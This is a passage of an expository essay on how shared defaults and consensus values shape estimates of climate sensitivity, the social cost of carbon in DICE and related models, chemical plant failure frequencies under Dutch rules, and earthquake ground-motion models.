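The meaning of the range also changed. Lahn summarises this part of the argument in *Boundary Objects*. Modellers first used sensitivity to compare models, by doubling the carbon dioxide in each and seeing how far its temperature rose. The range summarised how much the models differed. When assessments had to explain the results to governments, the range became a statement about the real climate. By 1995, it was one of IPCC chair Bert Bolin's key messages to the first conference of the parties to the UN climate convention in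 Berlin. Policymakers' interest then created demand for more research into sensitivity as a property of the Earth.

Without a stated probability, the same range can imply risks of extreme warming that differ more than a hundredfold. If climate sensitivity follows a bell curve centred on 3°C, the chance that it exceeds 6°C is about 9% when the 1.5–4.5°C range is meant to contain the true value half the time. The chance falls to about 3% when the range is meant to contain it two-thirds of the time, as in later IPCC reports, and to about 0.05% when it is nine times out of ten. These figures are rough because real estimates are not symmetrical.

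### Asking the scientists separately

Granger Morgan and David Keith avoided the committee in *Subjective Judgments by Climate Experts* (1995) by interviewing 16 American climate scientists one at a time. Each scientist gave a full probability distribution for climate sensitivity. Most distributions were centred inside the official range, with a real chance of values outside it. One scientist disagreed radically and put nearly all the probability below 1°C.

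The individual distributions show how much doubt and dissent a single consensus range can leave out, including one scientist's view that would disappear in a committee's summary. They are less informative about anchoring. An interview protects a scientist from pressure by colleagues in the room, but all 16 had worked for years in a field where everyone knew the Charney range. A scientist might have centred a distribution near 3°C after carefully weighing the models or because they remembered the published figure.

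### The case that the evidence did not justify a change

Andrew Dessler, a climate scientist, rejects the idea that uncertainty stayed the same after 1979. He told Hausfather that the Charney committee knew so little about the climate that its uncertainty estimate was "way, way too small". Researchers then learned more about the climate, which should have narrowed the range, and about what they had been missing, which should have widened it. On Dessler's account, the two effects roughly cancelled out. He suspected that the later range was too wide, so the same numbers could be overconfident in 1979 and overcautious 40 years later.

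The IPCC sometimes changed the range in response to evidence. It raised the lower end to 2°C in 2007, then returned it to 1.5°C in 2013, partly because estimates from temperature records since the nineteenth century were low. For example, a widely discussed 2013 paper by Alexander Otto and colleagues gave a best estimate of 2°C. Not all methods produced the published figure. Among the studies since 2000 that Hausfather collected, those based on temperature records centred on about 2°C, and most other kinds on about 3°C.

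The range did not necessarily become more accurate when it changed in response to evidence. Kate Marvel and colleagues tested the method behind the low estimates of climate sensitivity on climate models, whose true sensitivity researchers can determine directly. Applied to the models' simulations of past warming, the method gave an average of 2.3°C, while the models' actual average was 3.1°C. When they used versions of the models that followed the observed sea temperatures, the method gave only 1.8°C. The pattern of recent warming had apparently hidden feedbacks that will appear later. The test is similar to a set of calibration questions, except that the answers come from models that may share faults.

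The models aren't completely protected from the stopping problem. A climate model's sensitivity emerges from the simulated physics and isn't entered directly. But Thorsten Mauritsen and Erich Roeckner explained in 2020 how they and their colleagues had adjusted a German model to a sensitivity of about 3°C so that it would match the observed warming. They had a good reason and were open about it. Even so, anyone who counts that model as independent support for 3°C is counting the temperature record twice.

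### What finally narrowed the range

In the late 2010s the models' estimates started to differ more. About 35% of the new generation had sensitivities above 4.5°C, while the highest in the previous generation was 4.7°C. Attempts to pick out the best models by comparing them with observations had given conflicting results, with 3–4.8°C for models with realistic low clouds and 2.2–3.4°C for those with realistic temperature variations.

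Steven Sherwood and colleagues (2020) combined evidence from the physics of individual feedbacks, the warming since the nineteenth century, and the climates of the distant past. For each possible climate sensitivity, they estimated how well it would explain each kind of evidence and multiplied the three likelihoods, so a value remained likely only if it was reasonably compatible with all three. Sensitivities below 2°C fitted none of them well, and the amount of cooling in the last ice age was strong evidence against values above 4.5°C. The likely range was 2.6°C to about 4°C. Hausfather's updated article reports that leaving out any one kind of evidence widened the range only to 2.3–4.5°C.

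The IPCC followed a similar approach in 2021 and did not treat the spread of the models' own sensitivities as direct evidence. Its range of 2.5–4°C is half as wide as Charney's, but its best estimate is again 3°C. The best estimate could have stayed the same because later researchers anchored on it, or because the first estimate was lucky or well judged. The narrower range is better evidence of learning than the unchanged estimate, because Sherwood and colleagues set out which evidence excluded the values at each end, and other researchers can challenge each step.

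James Hansen and colleagues argued in 2023 for a climate sensitivity of about 4.8°C, based largely on evidence about past climates. In 2024, Vincent Cooper and colleagues reanalysed the last ice age, combined the results with other evidence and estimated 2.9°C, with a likely range of 2.4–3.5°C. The IPCC has not yet published its next full assessment, and Romero-Wilcock and Wieners (2026), in *Sensible climate policy in years of (still) uncertain climate sensitivity*, still simulate policies that have to be adopted before the value is known.

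The speed of light was easier to settle because a surveyor could measure a distance on the ground and compare it with the radar measurement. Climate sensitivity can't be checked this way, because the climate takes many centuries to reach equilibrium and people won't hold carbon dioxide at exactly double its old level for that long. Scientists have to infer the value from partial checks, each of which needs a model to interpret. It is reassuring that three kinds of evidence point to 3°C, but they could still be wrong together, as four methods once were about the speed of light. Economists who put a single climate sensitivity into their models therefore adopt a number whose error nobody has yet been able to measure.

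## Climate-economy models rerun with different defaults

One of those economists is William Nordhaus of Yale University, who built the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy (DICE) around 1990. Its 2016 version has a climate sensitivity of 3.1°C. Nordhaus shared the model with other researchers early on, and it became one of the most widely used in climate economics. Anyone can change a default value and rerun the model to measure how much that default contributes to the result.

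### How DICE values a tonne of carbon dioxide

DICE treats the world as one economy that makes a single general-purpose good from capital and labour. Production emits carbon dioxide. One set of equations, the carbon cycle, gives the amount that stays in the atmosphere, and a second set gives the resulting temperature. Warming then destroys a share of output. In DICE-2016 this share is 0.00236 × T², where T is the warming in °C, so 3°C destroys about 2.1% of output and 6°C about 8.5%. People can consume the rest, invest it or spend it on cutting emissions. The computer searches for the path that gives the highest total well-being over the coming centuries.

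With Nordhaus's default values, the emissions path he calls economically optimal lets the world warm by 3.5°C by 2100, whereas governments agreed in Paris in 2015 to stay well below 2°C. In *Climate economics support for the UN climate targets*, Hänsel, Drupp and Johansson (2020) investigated whether this gap came from Nordhaus's method or from the values he put into it.

DICE also produces the social cost of carbon, which *Solving stochastic climate-economy models* (2024) defines as the economic harm from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. In principle, a modeller runs DICE with and without the extra tonne, takes the difference in damage for every future year, and converts these differences into a single sum in today's money. Governments use it to judge regulations. If a rule would prevent a million tonnes of emissions at a cost of $50 million, its climate benefits alone justify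 it when the social cost of carbon is $60 a tonne, but not when it is $40.

### The discount rate

Converting future damage into today's money requires a discount rate. DICE gets its rate from the Ramsey rule, named after the British mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = ρ + η × g

Here *g* is the yearly growth of consumption per person. The pure rate of time preference, ρ, measures how much less people's well-being counts for each year further in the future, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. In an example from Hänsel and colleagues, the economy grows by 2% a year, so people are seven times richer after a century. Before applying ρ, an extra dollar for them is worth as much as 14 cents today if η is 1, and 6 cents if η is 1.45.

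DICE-2016 uses ρ = 1.5% and η = 1.45. With growth of 2%, the discount rate is 1.5 + 1.45 × 2 = 4.4%. Nicholas Stern's review of climate economics for the British government uses ρ = 0.1%, to allow for the small risk that humanity dies out, and η = 1. With the same growth, the rate is 2.1%.

The present value of damage that occurs *t* years from now is the damage multiplied by e^(−rt). A hundred dollars of damage a century from now is therefore worth $1.23 today with the DICE values and $12.25 with Stern's, about ten times as much. The change in ρ accounts for a factor of about four and the change in η for a factor of about 2.5.

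The social cost of carbon changes less than tenfold because some of the damage comes sooner. If an extra tonne caused a dollar of damage every year forever, starting now, the total would be worth $23 at a 4.4% discount rate and $48 at 2.1%.

In *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*, Barrage and Nordhaus (2023) set ρ and η so that the model matches market interest rates and returns on capital, because they want to describe how people actually trade the present against the future. Stern began with the ethical question of whether people should count for less because they are born later. Better data could correct an error about interest rates but could not settle that question. If every team kept ρ at 1.5%, their agreement would therefore hide a range of defensible views, and it might not make sense to ask how far they all were from a true value.

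### What discounting experts choose

For *Discounting disentangled* (2018), Drupp, Freeman and colleagues surveyed 627 authors who had published on discounting in leading journals. The 2014 survey asked for their own values for the discounting parameters, and 185 replied with numbers. The questionnaire gave no default values to copy, although many respondents must have known the values that Nordhaus and Stern used.

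The median answer was 0.5% for ρ and 1 for η, both lower than in DICE-2016. The most common answer for ρ was zero, and the highest was 8%. Recommended discount rates ran from 0% to 10%, but more than three-quarters of the experts found a rate of 2% acceptable.

| Source of the values | ρ | η | Rate at 2% growth | $100 of damage in 100 years, valued today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICE, 1994 version | 3% | 1 | 5.0% | $0.67 |
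| DICE-2016 | 1.5% | 1.45 | 4.4% | $1.23 |
| DICE-2023 | 1% | 1.5 | 4.0% | $1.83 |
| Median answers to the survey | 0.5% | 1 | 2.5% | $8.21 |
| Stern's review | 0.1% | 1 | 2.1% | $12.25 |

*The Ramsey rule with different values for its two parameters.*

The survey also raised doubts about the formula. Drupp and colleagues put each expert's own parameters, including a growth forecast, into the Ramsey rule and got a median rate of 3%. When they asked the same experts directly for a discount rate, the median was 2%. Many experts wanted to account for things the rule omits, such as uncertainty about growth and the increasing scarcity of nature. A team that replaces both of DICE's parameters but keeps the formula therefore still uses a default that most specialists would not follow.

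The comparison with DICE is not exact, because Drupp and colleagues asked for a rate to apply to benefits already adjusted for risk, while Nordhaus matches his model to returns on capital that include a reward for taking risks. This difference may explain part of the gap between 2% and 4.4%.

### What happens to optimal warming

Hänsel and colleagues reran DICE with the survey answers in two ways. They ran the model separately for each of 173 experts and took the median of the results, and they also ran it once using the median of each parameter. With the rest of DICE-2016 unchanged, the optimal warming in 2100 fell from 3.5°C to 3.1°C by the first method and to 2.5°C by the second.

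They then replaced other defaults as well, one after another.

| Version of DICE | Nordhaus's discounting | Median of experts' results | Median of experts' parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original DICE-2016 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| New climate module and damages | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Also lower emissions of other greenhouse gases | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Also carbon removal from 2050 and limits on the speed of cuts | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

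*Optimal warming by 2100, in °C, as Hänsel and colleagues replaced more of the defaults.*

The effect of a default depends on the other values in the model. Changing both discounting parameters to the experts' median values lowered optimal warming by 1°C in the original model, but by 0.5°C after the climate module and damages had been updated. A modeller who tests one default at a time could therefore misjudge its importance.

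When rerun with updated values, Nordhaus's method can yield a policy that roughly meets the Paris target, even with his discounting. In the final version, the resulting policy kept warming in 2100 below 2°C under 76% of the experts' views on discounting.

The reruns also show that using a single pair of discounting parameters can hide wide disagreement among experts. DICE-2016 put the social cost of carbon in 2020 at $37. Anyone who ran the fully updated model with Nordhaus's parameters would get $82, while the experts' median parameters gave $208. The median of the experts' results was $119, and the middle 95% ran from $21 to $528, a 25-fold range.

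Nobody can observe the optimal warming or the true social cost of carbon, so a rerun can show how much a result depends on a default, but not whether $119 is closer to the truth than $37. Hänsel and colleagues also chose which defaults to replace, and they list several things they left unchanged, including the risk of climate tipping points and the differences between rich and poor regions.

### Errors that cancelled out in the climate module

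The climate module is easier to check, because economists can compare it with large climate models. Those models are far too slow to run inside an economic model. One of the best known takes more than 3,000 processor hours to simulate a single year. The climate module is therefore an emulator, a few equations whose parameters should reproduce the large models' overall behaviour.

Folini, Kübler and colleagues (2021), in *The climate in climate economics*, gave the DICE-2016 emulator four tests that climate scientists commonly use.

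| Test | Result for DICE-2016 |
|---|---|
| Add 100 billion tonnes of carbon to the air at once | Too much carbon stays in the air |
| Quadruple the carbon dioxide in the air at once | Warming is slower than in any of the large models |
| Raise carbon dioxide by 1% a year | Warming is within the large models' range |
| Follow past emissions and four future scenarios | Passes, but does better with high emissions than with deep cuts |

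*Tests of the DICE-2016 climate module by Folini and colleagues.*

The large models have a fast and a slow response to a sudden change. The fast response takes about four years in the average large model but 40 in DICE-2016. This slow warming makes DICE-2016's temperature too low, while its excess carbon makes it too high. In ordinary scenarios the two errors partly cancel, so a user who looked only at the final temperature would have found it plausible. But in the scenario with optimal emission cuts, DICE-2016 produced temperatures outside the large models' range.

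The errors also made the social cost of carbon too sensitive to the discount rate, because the choice of rate matters more when damage is delayed. In the example of a dollar of damage every year for ever, lowering the rate from 4.4% to 2.1% roughly doubles the discounted total if the damage starts now. If it starts 50 years later, the total rises almost sevenfold, from $2.50 to $16.70. Some of the apparent importance of the dispute between Nordhaus and Stern therefore came from badly chosen climate parameters.

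When Folini and colleagues recalibrated the emulator to the average of the large models, it passed all four tests. With Nordhaus's economic parameters, the social cost of carbon hardly changed. The model's long-term warming fell by about one degree, and this cost became much less sensitive to the discount rate. The old defaults thus gave a reasonable answer for the case Nordhaus had published, but misleading ones when researchers changed the discount rate.

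An earlier study by Simon Dietz and colleagues had found similar faults and recommended replacing the climate modules in economic models. Folini and colleagues disagreed, because the DICE equations worked well with better values. Hänsel and colleagues compromised by replacing the carbon cycle and recalibrating the temperature equations. They had found that the DICE carbon cycle approximated conditions with far higher emissions than the Paris target allows. Its parameters may have suited Nordhaus's scenarios but overstated the effect of emissions in scenarios with deep cuts. The new module lowered optimal warming by 0.5°C.

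Even a well-calibrated emulator leaves considerable uncertainty. Folini and colleagues also fitted theirs to the large models with the strongest and weakest responses. Their climate sensitivities ranged from 2.15°C to 4.55°C, and the social cost of carbon differed by a factor of four if damage rose with the square of temperature. Many economists explore this uncertainty by changing only the climate sensitivity. Folini and colleagues found that this shortcut gives significantly different results because it leaves the speed of warming at its default.

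This is better evidence of a faulty default than the reruns with new discount rates, because the emulator could be checked against a benchmark. But the benchmark consists of other models, which could share errors. *Building Interpretable Climate Emulators for Economics* (2024) gives economists a way to avoid relying on one set of values. It explains how to fit an emulator to the average of the large models or to extreme cases, so a user has to choose a target.

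### Damage estimates that repeat one another

The damage function has the weakest evidence behind it. Researchers have estimated the cost of warming by adding up effects on separate sectors, by asking experts, and by comparing hot and cold countries or years. Nordhaus and others combined these results into one curve using meta-analysis, a statistical method that works best when the studies are independent.

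Peter Howard and Thomas Sterner found in 2017 that five of the 13 studies in Nordhaus's 2013 meta-analysis were his own and four came from the two other main modellers in the field. Authors had often updated their old estimates or based new ones on published figures. Even the most recent estimates built up sector by sector relied on data from the 1990s.

Suppose one study puts the damage at 2% of output, two later ones base their figures on it and also report 2%, and a fourth study with new data finds 8%. The average of the four is 3.5%. If the first three count as one, the average is 5%. Counting the repeated studies separately pulls the average towards the oldest estimate and makes it look more certain, because three of the four results are identical.

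Howard and Sterner counted an estimate as a duplicate if its author had later updated it with the same method, or if it cited an estimate already in the collection. After other exclusions, they had 43 estimates from 35 studies. Removing the duplicates left 26 estimates from 20 studies and raised the average damage, across many levels of warming, from 6.3% to 9.5% of output. In their preferred analysis, which left out estimates for warming above 4°C, removing duplicates nearly doubled the estimated effect of temperature on non-catastrophic damage and increased the statistical uncertainty.

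Hänsel and colleagues put the resulting function into DICE. It sets the damage from 3°C of warming at 6.7% of output, compared with 2.1% in the original. With the climate module already updated, this lowered optimal warming from just under 3°C to 2.2°C.

Howard and Sterner's analysis has weaknesses. Their preferred version used only 21 estimates, and the effect of the duplicates was no longer statistically significant when they included warming above 4°C. They also had to decide which studies were too similar to count separately. Still, they could trace how the estimates depended on each other, which outsiders cannot do for most groups of teams that appear to agree.

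Estimates of climate damage still vary widely after duplicates are removed, although meta-analysis was supposed to produce a consensus. Tol (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the total economic impact of climate change*, used more estimates and separated studies of weather from studies of climate, which Howard and Sterner had combined. *Between Two Worlds* (2022) points out that Nordhaus used two damage functions in the published version of his Nobel lecture. Both came from meta-analyses, but they had vastly different implications for policy.

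### Published estimates and their authors' opinions

Besides repeated studies, selective reporting can make published numbers misleading. A researcher who discards a result because it looks too low makes the same mistake as a physicist who looks for faults only in surprising results. Havranek, Irsova and colleagues (2015) found signs that researchers were less likely to report a social cost of carbon if its margin of error included zero, which may have biased the published average upwards. The signs were stronger in peer-reviewed journals than in unpublished papers. After correction, the average lay between $0 and $134 per tonne of carbon (at most about $37 per tonne of carbon dioxide). Howard and Sterner found no such publication bias in their damage estimates.

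In *Synthesis of evidence yields high social cost of carbon due to structural model variation and uncertainties*, Moore, Drupp and colleagues (2024) collected 1,823 estimates of the social cost of carbon from 147 studies published between 2000 and 2020. Without the most extreme values, the average for 2020 was $132 a tonne. They also surveyed the studies' authors, who on the whole thought the literature put the cost too low. The surveyed authors considered its discount rates too high, its treatment of damages incomplete and its range of model structures too narrow.

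Moore and colleagues then trained a statistical model on the published estimates and used it to predict the cost for the structures and discount rates that the experts preferred. The average rose to $283.

This resembles the invented example, in which teams B and C adopted the defaults and stopped reporting part of what they believed. An economist may think that DICE discounts the future too heavily and still publish results with its discount rate so readers can compare them with earlier work. But there are other explanations. New model structures take years to build, and experts may have changed their minds since they published. Those who replied to the survey may also differ from those who did not. The gap between $132 and $283 shows that published estimates can be a poor guide to what specialists think, but not which figure is closer to the true cost.

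### Common inputs for three models

In 2009, US government departments used very different values for carbon. One fuel economy rule for cars used $2 a tonne for damage to the United States and $33 for damage to the whole world. The government set up the Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon, which published common values and its method in a *Technical Support Document* in 2010.

As *Quantifying the economic risks of climate change* notes, the government used three models, DICE, FUND and PAGE. The economist Richard Tol had developed FUND, and Chris Hope had developed PAGE. Each had its own default inputs, so their published results differed for many reasons at once. The working group gave all three models the same inputs:

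- **Discounting:** constant rates of 2.5%, 3% and 5%, in place of each model's own formula.
- **The future economy:** five scenarios for population, output and emissions.
- **Climate sensitivity:** a probability distribution with a median of 3°C and a two-thirds chance of a value between 2°C and 4.5°C.

It left the rest of each model, including the damage functions, as the developers had built it. It ran each model 10,000 times for every combination of scenario and discount rate, with different random draws each time.

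| Discount rate | DICE | PAGE | FUND | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $9 | $7 | −$1 | $5 |
| 3% | $28 | $30 | $6 | $21 |
| 2.5% | $42 | $49 | $14 | $35 |

*Social cost of carbon for a tonne emitted in 2010, in 2007 dollars, averaged over the five scenarios.*

The common inputs necessarily removed all disagreement between the models about discounting, economic growth and climate sensitivity, but not about damage. At a discount rate of 3%, DICE and PAGE gave results about five times as high as FUND's. FUND allows for more benefits from moderate warming, for example in farming, and at 5% these outweighed the harm. Since the inputs were the same, the difference had to come from the models' own equations and parameters. Steven Rose, Delavane Diaz and Geoffrey Blanford later examined the parts of each model separately and compared their intermediate results, which is much easier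 when the inputs match.

The shared inputs made the models' errors more correlated. If 3% is too high a discount rate, all three results in that row are too low, and averaging them does not correct the error. DICE and PAGE also relied on some of the same early research on damages, so their close agreement at 3% is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent estimates would be. The $21 average is also an odd summary, because none of the models gave a result close to it.

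Nevertheless, the working group had a good case for what it did. It wanted departments to value a tonne of carbon dioxide consistently. Otherwise, one department could spend $30 to prevent a tonne of emissions while another rejected a measure that would do so for $10. The group published the inputs and the results of each model. It showed its uncertainty about discounting by giving departments all three averages, and it added a fourth value of $65 for the possibility of much higher damage. Readers could therefore see which agreement the group had imposed and which differences remained.

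This kind of consistency does not extend across countries. Hänsel and colleagues note that German official guidance used about $200 a tonne. President Trump disbanded the US working group in 2017, President Biden revived it, and Trump disbanded it again in January 2025.

### DICE-2023 and later work

Barrage and Nordhaus changed all three kinds of default in the next version of the model. They lowered ρ from 1.5% to 1% and raised η slightly, because market interest rates had fallen. The average discount rate for 2020 to 2100 went down from 4.2% to 3.9%, a small change compared with the gap between DICE and the survey. They also adopted FAIR, the simple climate model from which Hänsel and colleagues had taken their carbon cycle.

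The new default raises the damage from 3°C of warming to 3.12% of output, the sum of three parts: 1.62% from an updated literature review, 1% from a study of tipping points, and 0.5% from a judgemental allowance for everything else. About a sixth of the default is therefore the two modellers' informed guess. Users can see this in the modellers' explanation but not in the model itself, which contains only the coefficient 0.003467 and so makes the estimate look like a precise measurement.

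Barrage and Nordhaus report that the changes greatly raised the social cost of carbon and lowered the optimal temperature. They warn that the damage function is meant for warming of 1°C to 4°C, and that the underlying studies mostly leave out biodiversity loss, extreme events and social unrest.

Howard (2026) presented an update of the 2017 meta-analysis of climate damages at a workshop in January 2026. A new search had expanded the data from 26 estimates in 20 studies to 105 in 38, with duplicates removed. Two reviewers entered the data separately, and the team set its selection criteria beforehand. The average study now contributes almost three estimates, which may share errors even if none is a copy, so their weighting matters. An update of Howard and Sterner's analysis puts the damage from 3°C of warming, excluding catastrophes, at between 3.2% and 9.2% of output. The upper figure is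 about three times the DICE-2023 value, and the range depends on how the analysis treats effects on economic growth.

Other critics object to the form of the damage function as well as its values. CleanTechnica's *How Climate Economics Got the Risks Wrong* (2026) describes a study by researchers associated with the University of Exeter and the think tank Carbon Tracker. They argue that economic models underestimate the risks by relying on average temperatures, smoothing the damage over time and ignoring sudden shocks and failures that spread. Doubling a coefficient would not answer this objection. If the objection is right, teams that choose their own parameters but share the formula will make the same mistake.

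### Why researchers keep the old values

Some researchers have continued to use DICE-2016 since the new version appeared. *Scenario-based actuarial climate risk assessment via calibration of the DICE model* (2025) mentions the 2023 version, then still a test release, but uses the older one because other studies had tested and analysed it well. This is a sensible reason for choosing the software, since many users will have found its bugs, but a weaker reason for trusting the parameters, because those tests were how researchers discovered that the climate module was badly calibrated.

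In *Climate uncertainty impacts on optimal mitigation pathways and social cost of carbon*, Smith, Al Khourdajie and colleagues (2023) also began with the 2016 version because it was well known and well documented. They then modified it and compared their results with both official versions, so the old defaults served as a reference point.

Hänsel and colleagues kept the climate sensitivity at 3.1°C after checking that it agreed with recent central estimates. Because they stated this reason, a reader can dispute it. They also deliberately changed as little of the model as possible.

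For some papers, it hardly matters whether the values are realistic. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) uses DICE-2016 as an illustration in a review of methods, and *Solving stochastic climate-economy models* uses it as a classical example to demonstrate a new way of computing solutions. Keeping the standard values lets readers compare methods. This becomes a problem only if someone later collects the resulting carbon costs and counts each as a new estimate.

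In other cases, the influence of the defaults has to be inferred. *Logical and empirical flaws in applications of simple climate-economy models* (Füssel, 2006) lists 17 studies in which other researchers used DICE or its regional version. The list proves that they reused the model, but many had adapted it, and a citation does not show which values they left unchanged or why. Füssel found that the code for one adapted version discounted the future differently from the published description. He could discover this only after a co-author sent him the code.

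Researchers could partly test whether authors follow the default by comparing the values of ρ in papers that used DICE before and after DICE-2023 lowered the default from 1.5% to 1%. If authors switched to 1% without giving a reason, that would suggest they do. Some might have lowered ρ anyway, because they had noticed the same fall in interest rates as Barrage and Nordhaus. Papers built on other models could serve as a comparison group, since their authors saw the same interest rates but did not receive the new default.

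## Prescribed values in plant safety, earthquake hazard and emissions reporting

In the Netherlands, the government prescribes both the computer program and the table of failure frequencies that a company storing dangerous chemicals must use to model its risk. A failure frequency is the average number of times a year that a tank, pipe or other part breaks. Unlike an economist using DICE, the company can't replace a default it distrusts. The rule addressed a problem that a European exercise had measured a few years earlier.

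### Seven teams and one ammonia store

From 1998 to 2001, seven teams from six countries analysed the risks of the same ammonia store in a project called ASSURANCE. The teams came from regulators, consultancies, research institutes and a university. The site had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes, ten smaller pressurised tanks, a pipeline, and terminals for ships and trucks. All the teams received the same documents, and the organisers arranged a site visit and answered their questions. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002) compared the results in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*.

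Each team first used its own methods and data. Six calculated how often each accident in a common set would occur. The seventh counted how many independent safety barriers would have to fail, which gives no frequency to compare. After the first results, the organisers fixed some inputs, such as pipe lengths and the number of deliveries a year, and the teams recalculated.

| Accident | Teams' own inputs | Some common inputs |
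|---|---|---|
| Rupture of a 10-inch pipe | 20,000 | 6 |
| Rupture of a 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank | 6,800 | 44 |
| Rupture of the 8-inch feed pipe | 42 | 26 |
| Rupture of a 4-inch pipe to the fertiliser plant | 12 | 19 |
| Failure of the truck unloading arm | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Rupture of a truck's tank | 150 | 3,100 |

*Highest estimated frequency divided by the lowest, for six of the accidents in ASSURANCE.*

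Lauridsen and colleagues concluded that the common inputs had narrowed most ranges to between tenfold and a hundredfold, with the truck unloading arm as the exception. But the range for the truck's tank grew, because one team raised its estimate more than 600-fold.

The teams' estimates for the 10-inch pipe moved closer together but did not necessarily become more accurate. One team had assumed the pipe carried ammonia for 20 hours a year, while two others had assumed it ran all the time. The plant's staff could have told them which was right, but they had only limited involvement in the exercise. The organisers set the figure at 8,000 hours, and the estimates moved to within a factor of six of each other. If the pipe ran for only 20 hours, all the new estimates are 400 times too high.

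Two teams had initially used almost the same rupture rate for the feed pipe, about one per ten million metres of pipe a year. Their first answers differed by a factor of 19 because one applied the rate to 50 metres of pipe and the other to 966. Once every team used a common length of ten metres, these two teams and a third all got 9 × 10⁻⁷ ruptures a year. All three results probably come from the same handbook rate, though an outsider might count them as separate estimates.

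Another team may have agreed more closely with the others only because it left out external damage. It first estimated the feed pipe's failure frequency at 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ a year, mostly because of such damage, and then lowered it to 4.6 × 10⁻⁶. The common inputs can't explain the change, since the team had already used the same length and operating hours. The new figure is exactly what the handbook rate gives after a correction factor of five, with nothing added for external damage. The team's new figures for the other four pipes fit the same pattern, so it seems to have dropped what it had considered the main cause of failure. A later report by RIVM, the Dutch National Institute for Public Health and the Environment, concluded that failure frequencies for natural gas piping should include events such as vehicle impacts and lifting operations.

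The same team gave by far the highest estimate for the truck unloading arm. It had split the accident into four possible causes: the arm breaks, the truck moves by accident, a flange is defective, or someone connects the flanges badly. Handbooks gave a rate only for the first. The team had to guess the rates for the other three, and those guesses made up most of the total. Lauridsen and colleagues call the result exceptionally pessimistic and note that the other estimates fall within a hundredfold range. They may be right about the guesses, but teams that count only causes with a published rate will agree more closely with each other, regardless of how often the other causes lead to accidents.

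Despite the large differences, the six teams largely agreed on which accidents were most and least likely, which helps a plant manager decide what to fix first. But the individual teams were probably too confident in their numbers, as physicists have been in their estimates of physical constants. Lauridsen and colleagues recall an earlier European exercise on the reliability of technical systems, in which each team's stated margin of error was much narrower than the range of the teams' answers.

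### How far away the houses must be

These differences can affect where people are allowed to live, because planners often use individual risk, the yearly chance that an accident at the plant would kill someone who stayed at a given spot day and night. In ASSURANCE, the area where this risk exceeded one in a million had an average radius of 820 metres according to one team and 1,676 metres according to another. The larger area covers 8.8 square kilometres, about four times the smaller one. At a risk of one in 100,000, the radius ranged from 125 to 1,310 metres.

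Part of the variation came from estimates of how far the gas would spread. If a ship's tank broke in unfavourable weather, one team estimated that the ammonia could still kill 1% of people at a distance of 65 metres, while two others put that distance at ten kilometres. The teams did not know how much of the liquid would evaporate after it hit the water and assumed values from 8% to 60%, a range that experiments could narrow.

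In other cases the teams were answering different questions. Some took a "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank to mean that all the ammonia escaped at once, while others assumed that the outer concrete wall would hold the liquid. Lauridsen and colleagues recommend a common definition, which removes this kind of disagreement without hiding what any team knows.

### One program and one table

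Dutch law forbids houses where the individual risk exceeds one in a million a year. Uijt de Haag, Gooijer and colleagues explain in *Evaluation of the Use of the Prescribed Quantitative Risk Assessment Method* that such a strict limit requires transparent and robust results, so the government decided in 2006 to prescribe the calculation method. Analysts must use a program called SAFETI-NL and a manual that lists the accidents to consider and their frequencies. The Committee for the Prevention of Disasters (1997) had already published a handbook on probabilities meant to promote standardised calculations.

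The main argument for a prescribed method is equal treatment. Suppose two companies own identical ammonia stores, each with a plot of building land 1,200 metres away. If one company hires the ASSURANCE team that calculated a radius of 820 metres and the other hires the team that calculated 1,676, only the first plot can have houses. A company could also look for a consultant who tends to produce small radii. With a prescribed method, both companies get the same result, and an official or a neighbour can check it. The method can treat companies equally even if its results are inexact, much as common inputs for the social cost of carbon let US departments value a tonne of carbon dioxide consistently.

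Beerens, Post and Uijt de Haag (2006), in *The use of generic failure frequencies in QRA*, traced the history of the Dutch frequencies to judge their credibility and proposed a way to update them. Many of the frequencies go back to a 1982 study of six industrial sites near Rotterdam, which itself relied on older data and expert judgement. The ASSURANCE teams' list of data sources includes that study, the Dutch handbook of 1999, and a 1974 British survey of defects in pressure vessels built to high standards. A team that consults all three may think they are independent, although the later ones partly repeat the earlier ones.

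Accident records can do little to correct the rarest frequencies. Several ASSURANCE teams put the frequency of sudden rupture of a pressurised tank at 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year, a common value. At that rate, a country with 10,000 such tanks would have one rupture every 200 years on average. If it recorded none in 20 years, the data would rule out only frequencies above about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ a year, 30 times the value in use. RIVM faced this difficulty in its study of gas piping because the Dutch gas industry's data contained no relevant leaks or ruptures.

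The prescribed table can therefore bias the risk estimates for every site in the country in the same direction. If ruptures are ten times as frequent as the table states, many houses stand too close to a tank, and a second analysis won't reveal the error because the second analyst has to use the same table. A company that buys a safer tank also gets no reduction in its calculated risk unless the table has a separate entry for that tank. When analysts could choose their own values, their disagreement at least warned planners that nobody knew the frequencies well.

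Revising the table is possible but slow. *Deriving Major Accident Failure Frequencies with a Storybuilder Analysis of Reportable Accidents* (2012) notes that updates used to require costly one-off investigations, and proposes using the accidents that the Dutch Labour Inspectorate already has to investigate. RIVM also called for better accident databases. A new frequency moves the legal boundary around every site with that kind of equipment, so a scientifically sound correction could leave existing houses inside a zone where the law forbids them. This gives officials a reason to wait for very strong evidence.

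### Earthquake models from teams that worked together

In earthquake engineering, a research community rather than a government supplied the shared inputs. A ground-motion model is an equation that uses an earthquake's magnitude, the distance to the fault and the type of soil to predict how strongly the ground will shake. Engineers use such models for building codes, dams and power plants. *NGA-West2 Research Project* (Bozorgnia, Abrahamson and colleagues, 2014) describes a large American programme in which five teams each developed a model from the same database.

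The database held 21,332 recordings, about six times as many as its predecessor. Each team could choose which recordings to use if it documented its criteria. The teams also helped check the data while they built their models, and exchanged ideas throughout. According to *Comparison of NGA-West2 GMPEs* (2014), typical predictions of the five models lie within a factor of about 1.5 to 2 of each other where data are plentiful, and within a factor of 2 to 3 at the extremes.

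Some of this agreement reflects learning from observations that could have turned out differently. The previous generation of models generally predicted too much shaking from small earthquakes. The programme added thousands of recordings of such earthquakes, which brought their number to 10,706, and Bozorgnia and colleagues report that the new models no longer have this fault.

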